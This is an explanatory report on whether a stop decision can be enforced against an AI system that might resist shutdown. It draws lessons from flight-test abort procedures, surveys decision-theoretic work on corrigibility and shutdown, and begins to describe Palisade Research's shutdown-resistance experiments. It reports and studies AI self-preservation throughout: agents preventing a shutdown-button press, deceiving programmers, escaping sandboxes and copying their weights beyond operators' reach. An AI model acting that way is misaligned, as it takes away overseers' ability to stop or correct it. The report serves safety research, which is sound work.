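# Enforcing a decision to stop an AI system that might resist shutdown

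## How flight test stops a test, and what it assumes about the aircraft

People who build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes need to halt one during a test, during training or after it has gone into everyday use. A stop decision is a decision to do this, made by the people with authority over the system. The order then has to take effect, but an AI system that can act for itself may be able to interfere. In laboratory experiments, current models sometimes resist shutdown. How far anyone can enforce a stop decision against a system that might resist is an open question in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm.

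Flight testing is an older discipline in which someone also has to be able to stop a test. Crews fly new or modified aircraft in conditions where nobody is sure how the aircraft will behave, and a test that isn't stopped in time can end in a crash. Engineers call the thing being tested the test article, a term that can also cover an AI system. The US Air Force publishes much of its procedure for stopping a test, including the wording of the radio calls, so outsiders can see who has the authority to stop a test, what triggers a stop, and how much the procedure depends on the aircraft having no stake in the outcome.

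### Conditions set before takeoff

Flight testers make most of their decisions on the ground. The Air Force Test Center's safety policy (2022) requires the test team to first write a plan that names each hazard peculiar to the test, its possible causes, the steps that make it less likely and what the crew will do if it happens anyway. A safety review board then examines the plan. The board consists of a chair, technical experts and an operations reviewer who knows that kind of testing, and none of them may have a vested interest in the test's success. *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) defines a vested interest as a personal stake in which the test would directly affect someone's finances, professional standing or reputation. It also advises against using prime contractors as independent reviewers, since their companies have a financial interest in the result. The chair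 must be a government employee outside the control of the organization that runs the test, with direct access to the commander.

The Test Center asks planners to write down their criteria for when to continue a test and, "more importantly when to stop." A commander then signs to accept the remaining risk, and riskier tests require a higher-ranking commander. A squadron commander signs for a low-risk test and a group commander for a medium-risk one. High-risk tests go to the commander of the Test Center, who may delegate the decision in writing to a wing commander. The Center does not accept silence as approval, so nobody may fly a plan that is still waiting for a response.

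The crew works from test cards, which are step-by-step sheets that follow the plan. Edwards Air Force Base's *Test Control and Conduct* (2019) requires each card to include the test limits, the go or no-go criteria, the recovery procedure and, for each maneuver, the tolerances that trigger a stop. If the aircraft exceeds the dive angle allowed on the card, the crew doesn't have to debate whether the dive is too steep, because that was settled before the flight.

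### The calls and who may make them

The Society of Flight Test Engineers distinguishes three calls in its guideline *Telemetry Control Room and Radio Communications*. "Knock it off," or "stop test," ends a test by normal means when nothing is dangerous but continuing would not yield useful data. "Abort," which the caller says three times, is an emergency instruction to stop the test immediately and return to safe flight as soon as possible. "Terminate" is the instruction to destroy or otherwise incapacitate the vehicle, and it applies only to vehicles equipped for it. The caller should also give the reason for a "knock it off" or "abort" call.

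Other organizations use the same words differently, even within one air force. The 53rd Wing's *Complex Test Mission Preparation and Control* (2021, last amended in March 2026) gives them a third set of meanings.

| Call | Society of Flight Test Engineers | Edwards Air Force Base | 53rd Wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock it off | Ordinary stop; no danger, but no useful data either | A dangerous situation is developing; all aircraft stop maneuvering and get to safe flight | Stop maneuvering for safety reasons; normally for aircrew only |
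| Abort | Emergency; stop at once and recover to safe flight | The maneuver will exceed its planned limits; begin the planned recovery | Urgent; stop maneuvering and make weapons switches safe |
| Terminate | Destroy or incapacitate the vehicle | Ordinary stop; continuing will not achieve the desired results | Stop the planned maneuver; less urgent than the other two calls |

The two meanings of "terminate" are dangerous to confuse. A controller at Edwards can use the word to end a turn that is producing poor data, while the Society uses it to mean blowing the vehicle up. Edwards therefore does not allow it as an ordinary stop call for remotely piloted aircraft. During weapons tests, when range controllers use it to order destruction, the test team may not use it at all. The USAF Test Pilot School, in *Flight Test Brevity Codes*, tells teams to define the calls in the briefing and rehearse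 them, because people often disagree about what they mean. It also advises that using the wrong word in an urgent call is better than saying nothing.

People who are not in charge of a test can still abort it. Under the Society's guideline, the flight crew, the radio operator on the ground and the crew of the chase aircraft, which flies alongside to watch, may each call an abort. A team can also authorize someone else in the control room beforehand. The 53rd Wing lets any member of the aircrew or control room abort a test when safety of flight is in doubt. A junior engineer there who thinks the test point is worthless can only recommend a stop to the test conductor, the person who talks to the crew, but can stop the test outright if the aircraft seems to be in danger. At Edwards, the pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft or the chase crew may take control of the aircraft for safety reasons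 without the control room's agreement.

Radio habits also protect this authority. Before an irreversible event, such as a weapon release, the person counting down says "five, four, three" and stays silent for the last two counts, so that anyone who wants to call an abort has a clear channel.

Missing data can be reason enough to stop a test, even without evidence that something has gone wrong. During a test the control room watches telemetry, the measurements that an aircraft radios to the ground. If critical data drop out, the Society's guideline has the radio operator call "knock it off," and if the ground can then no longer confirm that the flight is safe, the operator may call "abort." Edwards is stricter and ends the flight or the test whenever the control room loses any safety measurement named in the safety plan.

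### Flight termination systems

An abort call needs someone or something to act on it. A rocket has no pilot, and a drone's pilot can do nothing if the radio link is broken. Engineers therefore install a flight termination system on these vehicles, which ends the flight by destroying or disabling the vehicle to protect people and property. On a rocket, as Jonathan O'Callaghan explained in the magazine *Aerospace America*, it is typically a set of explosive charges that tear open the structure between the fuel and the oxidizer and set off the propellant. Smaller vehicles can come down more gently. The system on the Shadow, a small military drone, stops the engine and opens a parachute.

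Designers' first requirement for a termination system is that it work independently of the vehicle's other systems, so that a failure elsewhere cannot inhibit it. Operators use it when the vehicle's own guidance or controls have failed, and a destruct system that ran through the guidance computer would fail when the computer did. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required engineers to demonstrate a predicted reliability of 0.999 at the 95 percent confidence level, which allows about one failure in a thousand. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) counted both the hardware and the people who operate it as part of the safety system.

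Those people are also independent. At the 53rd Wing, the range safety officer, who is responsible for protecting the public, normally comes from the test range rather than the test director's team. If an uncrewed vehicle or weapon goes astray and danger is imminent, this officer may directly order its destruction, so the person who most wants the test to finish is not the only one who can stop it.

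The trigger is increasingly automatic. A human operator typically takes three to five seconds to decide whether to end a flight, Brian Hall of NASA told O'Callaghan, while an onboard computer needs milliseconds and can keep working after the rocket has passed over the horizon. Some designs end the flight without an order if contact is lost. In a U.S. Air Force procedure for the Shadow, an aircraft that has lost its radio link for 15 seconds flies to a set holding point and circles. If an hour passes without contact, the termination system engages automatically. Demsher notes that safety boards at Edwards review these lost-link procedures for each uncrewed aircraft, and may let one fly without a termination system if any wreckage would always stay within the range's land boundaries and clear of people and sensitive sites.

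### Stops that failed with nothing resisting them

On April 20, 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket on the first flight of the full vehicle. The rocket left its expected path, and the onboard safety system automatically issued a destruct command. The FAA (2023), the US aviation regulator, wrote to SpaceX that Starship broke up only "after an unexpected delay." O'Callaghan reports that the rocket tumbled in one piece for about 40 seconds before the atmosphere tore it apart. Fortune (2023), citing SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, put it at nearly a minute. SpaceX said all the detonators had fired as expected, but Musk said the tanks took far too long to rupture and the system needed a longer explosive cord.

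The computer detected the deviation and triggered the charges, but the rocket initially stayed intact. An automatic trigger that avoids a few seconds of human hesitation is little help if the explosives are too weak for the vehicle. The debris fell harmlessly into the Gulf of Mexico. The investigation led to 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system.

A lost link caused the second failure. On August 2, 2010, ground operators at Patuxent River, Maryland, lost contact with a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight. It was programmed to return to base if it lost contact, but FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it turned northwest and flew 32 kilometers the wrong way into the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News, in *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, reported that the aircraft was about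 40 miles from the city. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, and the Navy traced the fault to a software anomaly that let the aircraft depart from its preprogrammed procedures. The fault was in the aircraft's own software, which also ran the fallback for a lost link.

When every link fails, the remaining option is to stop the aircraft by force. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and the drone was on course to leave the country. U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009) reported that a crewed aircraft acted to bring it down in a remote area. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, a missile from an F-15E disabled the engine, and the Reaper's operator, who regained control at the last minute, steered it into the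 ground. This worked because there was only one Reaper and the Air Force knew where it was.

Flight termination can fail because of people as well as equipment. In 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket veered off course just after launch and crashed near a village. It carried a termination system, but Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that China had decided against using it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. The Chinese government reported six deaths; independent reports suggest hundreds. The opposite error occurred in 2017, on the first test flight of the Electron rocket in New Zealand. A safety officer ended the flight after losing contact, and the manufacturer, Rocket Lab, later found that a programming error in ground equipment had cut off the telemetry. Given what the officer knew, stopping was right. A team that treats missing data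 as danger will occasionally destroy a vehicle because of a fault on the ground, and people in aviation accept those losses.

### An AI agent at the controls

Flight testers have already tested AI agents that controlled a fighter jet. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, here the jet's controls, so that it can act over many steps without a person directing each one. In early December 2022, developers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 at the Air Force's test pilot school, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023 the jet began flying mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) described these as the first such tests in the air within visual range.

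Earlier versions of the agents had won all five of their simulated fights against human pilots, but Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that nobody had yet trained them to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. The live program therefore began with defensive maneuvers, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes. Its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to The Washington Times (2024).

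The Air Force had long prohibited machine learning in flight because of the high risk and the lack of independent control, according to an official account from Edwards Air Force Base. In the X-62A, safety pilots provided that control. They could disengage the AI independently of it, though they never had to during the dogfights. A safety pilot always flies in the X-62A, FlightGlobal noted in its report on a flight of May 3, 2024. The Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, sat in the other seat on that flight, and neither man touched the controls.

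This is good evidence that the agents flew acceptably on those flights, but weaker evidence that a pilot could stop one in the middle of a fight, since nobody had to. The arrangement will also be hard to carry over to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed and so will have no safety pilot on board. The tests are helping to shape those aircraft, and the Air Force expects to field more than a thousand of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

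### What all of this takes for granted

All of these procedures assume that the aircraft does not model the abort decision or act against it. Flight testers seldom need to state this assumption, because an aircraft has no internal representation of the fact that people may stop it or of the conditions under which they will. It does not make its telemetry look healthier when an engineer is watching for trouble, or change radio frequency to avoid an abort call.

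A reliability figure like 0.999 depends on the assumption that the vehicle will not resist being stopped. The figure describes how often parts fail, and parts do not fail more often when failure would keep the vehicle flying. The assumption also held when engineers repaired Starship's destruct system and the Fire Scout's software, since neither vehicle was going to look for a way around the repair. Without it, a stop mechanism that has passed a thousand trials may still fail when the system under test has worked out what the mechanism is for.

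Some AI systems may not fit the assumption. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Developers regularly save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so someone could restart a halted training run from one of them. The developers of the X-62A's agents presumably kept copies of their software too, but a copy could not fly anything without a jet. An AI agent that works through ordinary software needs only computers and a network connection, and its tools may reach some of the systems its operators would use to shut it down.

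Developers try to limit this with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. A sandbox is the closest equivalent in AI testing to a closed flight range, but it relies on software and settings instead of distance, and flaws in them could let an agent out. The agent might then interfere with the stop or copy its weights to computers that its operator does not control. Even if the model does not misbehave, a thief who already has the weights can run a copy on machines that the operator's order will not reach.

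This report divides a stop into four steps: noticing the problem, deciding to stop, carrying out the stop, and keeping the system stopped. The ordering does not come from the aviation rules, but flight testing has an answer for each step. Telemetry and the rule on lost data help testers notice problems. The limits on the test cards and the wide authority to abort speed up the decision, though the Long March case shows that officials with a working destruct system can still decline to use it. The Starship and Fire Scout cases went wrong at the third step, after the need to act was clear.

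The fourth step gets the least attention in aviation because an aircraft on the ground stays there until somebody flies it. After an unexpected event that affects safety, the Air Force Test Center has the team put the test on hold and consult a safety officer who is independent of the project. Unrelated parts of the test may continue if that officer agrees. The team then has to write up what happened, what is known of the cause, and how it plans to resume. Only the commander who originally accepted the risk, or someone more senior, can let the suspended part restart. This is a sound way to restrain people who might rush to resume a test, but it would not stop a copy of a model that is still running somewhere else.

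## Theoretical arguments about why an agent would resist or accept shutdown

An AI agent may have something to gain by staying switched on, depending on its goals and on what it expects from the people who can stop it. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this with decision theory, the formal study of choice. They describe an idealized agent, assume that it picks whatever serves its goals best, and work out when it would let people turn it off. In much of this work, an agent "prefers" one option to another if it reliably picks that one when it could have either. The arguments don't depend on the agent having a survival instinct or any feelings about being switched off.

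### Instrumental convergence

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing considered keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments." Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI could have a reason to resist this even if nobody programmed it to protect itself, though some people have argued that it could not. Stuart Russell, a coauthor of *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), summarizes Omohundro's argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The paper explains the reasoning: a robot may be indifferent between running and not running, but it has a reason to stay on if it can't finish its task once it is off.

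The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, instrumental convergence, in 2012. He argued that certain intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so agents with very different goals will tend to share those aims. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) sets out how instrumental convergence leads to shutdown resistance, meaning behavior that prevents, delays or evades being turned off. For a wide range of goals, an agent improves its chances of success by preserving itself. Agents with those goals will therefore probably try to preserve themselves, and avoiding shutdown is one way to do that.

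Alexander Turner and colleagues modeled mathematically why an agent might avoid shutdown. As Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the model, the agent can go into a room on the left, go into a room on the right, or shut down. An agent that shuts down stays shut down, so it gives up everything it could have reached later. Shutting down would be the best choice only under a very particular set of rewards.

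In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) apply the same reasoning to changes in an agent's goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its current goal if it keeps pursuing it, so it has a reason to stop programmers from replacing that goal. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, arguing that an agent that gives up a goal is not failing to take the means to any goal it still has. Their objection doesn't apply to self-preservation, because shutdown stops an agent that still has its goal. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive powerful AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still count the tendency of agents with different goals to seek power and self-preservation as a challenge for alignment, the effort to make AI systems' goals match people's.

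### What a corrigible agent would do

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite these incentives. They set four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
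4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

These requirements go well beyond obeying shutdown commands. An agent that always shut down when told to would still fail to meet them if it had already built another agent that ignored such commands.

Programmers might try to make an agent accept shutdown by penalizing it for deceiving people or blocking its off switch. Soares and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers has a reason to look for methods the penalty does not cover. They would rather build an agent that has no incentive to deceive its programmers or block the switch.

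Soares and colleagues study a simplified agent that acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. It scores points for ordinary work if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 points. If shutting down is worth 3, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent gains by getting somebody to press it, and might deliberately do something harmful to alarm people into pressing it. Making the two amounts equal removes both incentives in this simple case, but an agent that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to keep it working. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements.

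### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a different agent, whose goal is to do what a person wants but which is unsure what that is. They model this as a game between a person and a robot, in which the robot moves first. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The person knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot has only an estimate.

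Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Leaving the off switch alone is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once, because her decision gives the robot information it lacks.

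Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *e*, which adds 6(1 − *e*) to the expected value, and mistakenly allows a bad one with probability *e*, which subtracts 4*e*. Deferring is therefore worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than the 2 points from acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4.

The limit of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts at once. With these payoffs, it defers only to a person who errs less often than it expects to err itself, so a more confident robot demands a better judge:

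| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring if the person never errs | Value of deferring if she errs 20% of the time | Robot defers only if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 | No rate is low enough |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person is perfectly rational, deferring to them is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, deferring is optimal only when the person is perfectly rational. For example, a robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and loses by deferring to one who can err at all.

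"The Off-Switch Game" argues that robots shouldn't always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure of what people want to be of much use. In the paper's simulations, uncertainty reduced the robot's value more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

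The robot in the game allows a stop because it expects the person to be right. If it came to believe that its judgment was better than hers, the same reasoning would lead it to go ahead. This obedience is weaker than the kind flight testers rely on, because a pilot who hears "abort" recovers the aircraft without first estimating how often the caller is wrong.

The argument that a robot would accept shutdown also depends on the robot having the right goal. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) explicitly assumes that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. A robot whose only goal was to make paperclips would learn nothing useful from a person's wish to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what people want in some other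 way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and decide for itself. Later work has mostly refined the mathematics. For example, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which chance sets the value of the action and only the person knows it.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley drops the assumption that the agent wants what people want. He asks how to design a powerful agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He is concerned with agents that know people can turn them off and are able to prevent it. MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, shuts down reliably because it has neither that knowledge nor that ability.

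His central theorem concerns an agent with three options: leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Each option changes only the probability that the button is pressed. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next.
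- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome that it prefers.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what will happen without the press, and to cause the press if it prefers what will happen after it.

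The result matters if agents often have such preferences. Thornley argues that useful agents will, provided that their preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options they either prefer one or treat the two as exactly equal. Take an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. It might have a short run or a long one and discover between zero and five facts in either, which makes 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairings, so in at least 30 it prefers to stop either earlier or later.

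Thornley argues that a useful agent would still find it worthwhile to tamper with the button when doing so takes time and energy. To be useful, an agent has to be patient, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice now to avoid being shut down later. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one, and that a period without discoveries is no better for it than being off. It would then give up the 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101.

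Developers could instead train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, which would violate the third assumption. Thornley doubts this would be reliable. An agent trained not to block the button may learn to avoid only that form of interference, and nobody can inspect a model well enough to tell. Its aversion might also be strong enough for every situation in training but too weak when much more is at stake.

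Thornley treats the theorems as a checklist for designers. To be sure that an agent won't interfere with the shutdown button, they must be sure that it violates at least one of the assumptions, preferably one it can violate and still be useful. He found no assumption that clearly qualified, but he thought completeness was worth a closer look.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences over trajectories. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Given a direct choice between a short trajectory and a long one, it picks at random.

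Having no preference between two options is different from rating them as equal. Thornley gives the example of choosing between pistachio and mint ice cream. Somebody may have no preference between them and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they had rated the two flavors as equal, the chips would have made them prefer the mint. Similarly, no improvement to a long trajectory, however large, makes Thornley's agent prefer it to a short one.

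Thornley argues that, outside toy problems, an agent never chooses outright how long it runs before shutdown. Whatever it does, it might stop early or late, and resistance only changes the odds. He argues that an agent with no preference between the lengths will not give anything up to change those odds, just as a customer who likes all the flavors equally won't bribe the shopkeeper to rig a wheel that picks one. He therefore rejects the objection that an agent that picks lengths at random would probably resist shutdown about half the time.

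Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90 percent chance of stopping early with one paperclip and a 10 percent chance of stopping later with three. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip in either case but reverses the odds, giving a 10 percent chance of stopping early with none and a 90 percent chance of stopping later with two. An ordinary maximizer expects 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 1.8 from resisting, so it resists. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each stopping time. If it stops early, one paperclip is better than none, and if it stops later, three are better than two. It therefore allows shutdown, even though it cares only about paperclips.

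The argument works only when resisting requires the agent to give something up. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, but he discusses exceptions. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Multiple off switches would help, since an agent is unlikely to block them all by accident. An agent might also treat its survival after resisting as evidence that it is powerful enough to make far more paperclips, in which case the argument's comparison would no longer hold. Thornley expects such an agent to devote very few resources to resisting and so to have little chance of success.

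New agents are a harder case, because a neutral agent could build helpers that are not neutral. Thornley answers that exact copies would be neutral too, and that making a capable agent with different preferences would probably require a training process that people could watch for. Even if the copies are neutral, an operator would still have to find every one and send it the order to stop.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a group that includes Thornley, tested whether training can produce this pattern. Their agents collected coins in small grids. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown, so an agent could have a short run or a longer one. An agent played the same grid repeatedly without remembering its earlier choices, and earned less for coins if it had already chosen that length often. For a coin of value *c*, the reward was

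λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *i* is the number of the current round, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect at this length. The researchers set λ to 0.9. If the agent has already chosen a length more often than its even share, its reward for choosing it again is multiplied by 0.9 for each extra time. Since the agent can't remember its choices, its best strategy is to pick the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

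The researchers scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always picks the same length, to 1, for one that picks each length half the time. On 200 grids that the agents had not seen in training, the two training methods produced average scores of 0.75 and 0.77. An agent that chose one length about 79 percent of the time would score 0.75, so these agents still leaned noticeably one way. A language model they trained on written versions of the task scored 0.96, but it was answering multiple-choice questions about an agent in a grid and did not face shutdown itself.

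The grid agents also scored 11 and 18 percent higher than conventionally trained agents on what the researchers call usefulness. This measure compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. An agent that picks a short run and takes the only coin within reach gets the maximum score, even if it could have collected ten times as much in a longer run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

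### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad questions how much these arguments prove and whether the benefits of the remedies outweigh their drawbacks. He focuses on the arguments' use against the claim that AI is not an existential risk because people could turn it off. The reply is that turning it off may be very hard. Thorstad argues that this reply works only if it is hard to build a competent agent that accepts shutdown in the situations where its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Evidence that agents resist shutdown in other situations is not enough.

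He thinks the argument from instrumental convergence has two gaps. First, an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and self-preservation can serve some of them while harming others. Nobody can infer that the agent will resist without knowing its goals and how much weight each one has. Second, the argument has to cover catastrophes, which would defeat many goals. An agent that cared even moderately about human welfare would have a strong reason to stop, so the argument must show that agents will give no weight to such things or that their other goals will outweigh a catastrophe. The companion paper makes a related point about Turner's model. Even if most agents would avoid shutdown, it takes a further argument to show that they would disempower humanity.

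On Thornley's theorem, Thorstad argues that it leaves out the request. When he tells his dog to drop something disgusting, the dog drops it, although it would have eaten the thing if he had said nothing. Thorstad adds a step to Thornley's model in which people can ask the agent to shut down before it chooses what to do about the button. The request could change the agent's choice in two ways:

- It is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so an agent that wants to avoid disasters may now prefer to stop. This is the logic of the off-switch game.
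- An agent that cares about people's wishes will no longer be indifferent to whether it tampers with the button, because tampering now means defying a request. One of Thornley's six assumptions then fails.

To support a prediction of catastrophe, the theorem would therefore need the further premise that agents will be badly confused about what people want, or largely unconcerned with it, even when people tell them emphatically. Thorstad accepts that perfectly aligned agents may be hard to build, but he notes that his dog often disobeys him and still won't eat him, so imperfect alignment need not be catastrophic.

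Thorstad is right about the missing premise, but his own account relies on one too. Both ways a request could work depend on training having given the agent some concern for people or for avoiding disaster, and Thornley worries that nobody can check how general or strong that concern is. An agent also learns little from a request if it believes it understands the situation better than the person asking.

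Thorstad's standard is also much higher than that of an operator, who needs a system to stop when halting a test, whether or not humanity is at stake. He finds Palisade Research's shutdown experiments too limited to support fears of catastrophe, but he doubts that even skeptics would dispute that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations unless developers act to prevent it.

### The price of neutrality

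Thorstad also objects that Thornley's remedy makes agents worse at their work. He compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he shouldn't pay because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept his money. The dodger ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad argues that the neutral agent similarly does its best with whatever length of life it gets, ignoring that it could get a longer one and do more good.

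Thornley had already answered an objection of this kind. He described a driver who refuses to pay for protection because, whether or not somebody smashes his windshield, he would rather have the money. The driver is making a mistake because he prefers paying and keeping the windshield intact to not paying and having it smashed. The neutral agent has no such preference for a longer life, so it isn't making a mistake, judged by its own preferences.

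This defends the agent's consistency, but its users still get less from it. In one of Cullen and colleagues' examples, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run, or a coin worth 4 if it first presses a button that gives it more time. A conventional agent presses the button and gets 4, while a perfectly neutral one gets 3 on average. If the larger coin were worth 400, the averages would be 400 and 201. Thorstad is right that the lost value can grow without limit, although with only two lengths to choose from, the neutral agent always averages at least half of what the conventional agent gets.

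The loss in real use is harder to estimate. Thornley argues that a neutral agent can still plan ahead, because it does not act as though it will stop soon. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now or $3 later, with a small chance of shutdown in between. It would add up what each option earns for each possible length of its run. The quick option earns $1 whether the agent stops early or late, for a total of $2. The investment earns nothing if it stops early and $3 if it stops late, for a total of $3, so it invests. But it won't use resources to make its own run longer. An operator who wants more work from it can leave it on. The loss would mainly be in jobs where an agent has to keep itself running with nobody there to help, and an agent that values staying on would be hard to stop in those same jobs.

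Thorstad concludes that researchers should find out how much agents resist shutdown, and why, before they accept this tradeoff. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, instead interprets the work on corrigibility as showing that nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent. It calls for limits on what a system can do and for outside controls that work without its cooperation. The theorems don't rule out a cooperative agent, since each depends on assumptions that a designer might be able to avoid. But relying on a model's cooperation is risky until somebody can verify that those assumptions don't hold for it.

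### From ideal agents to trained models

All of these results assume an agent whose goals and beliefs are given. Developers shape a model's goals indirectly, by adjusting its weights until it does well in training. The goals it ends up with, if "goals" is the right word, may differ from the ones they intended.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bridge this gap in 2023. As Thorstad describes their model, they assume that training fixes an agent's behavior in the situations it has met, and that every set of rewards consistent with that behavior is equally likely to be the one it learned. The agent then reaches a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. For any set of rewards that favors shutting down, they construct an equally likely one that favors carrying on by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some other state the agent can keep returning to. This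 works as long as the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. When there are many such states, most of the possible sets of rewards favor carrying on.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that modern models apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases, much as somebody who has learned not to steal won't steal an unattended albino snake just because they have never seen one. A model that has learned to honor requests may therefore honor a shutdown request in a new situation. He grants that training may include too few shutdown requests for this to be reliable, and supports adding more.

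Whether an agent resists shutdown may also depend on how it is trained. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that, if interruptions meet certain conditions, some learning algorithms eventually learn the same behavior they would have learned without interruptions. An agent trained this way doesn't learn to avoid interruptions merely because they reduce its reward.

In theory, resisting shutdown is rational for an agent that expects to achieve more by continuing to run, doesn't trust the people stopping it to know better, and gives too little weight to their wishes. Theory can't establish whether a particular trained model fits that description, or whether the model would act rationally if it did. To find out, researchers have to give the model an opportunity to interfere with its own shutdown and observe what it does.

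## Controlled experiments on whether models accept shutdown

Researchers usually give the model a task and let it discover partway through that someone is about to shut it down. Nearly all of these experiments use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a command line or an email account. The settings are artificial, so, as *The Law of Stop* points out, the experiments can show that models are capable of resisting shutdown but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

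### Interrupted math problems

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the AI safety group Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. They asked each model to solve simple math problems, which it had to request one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would shut down the computer it was running on. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and carried on with the problems.

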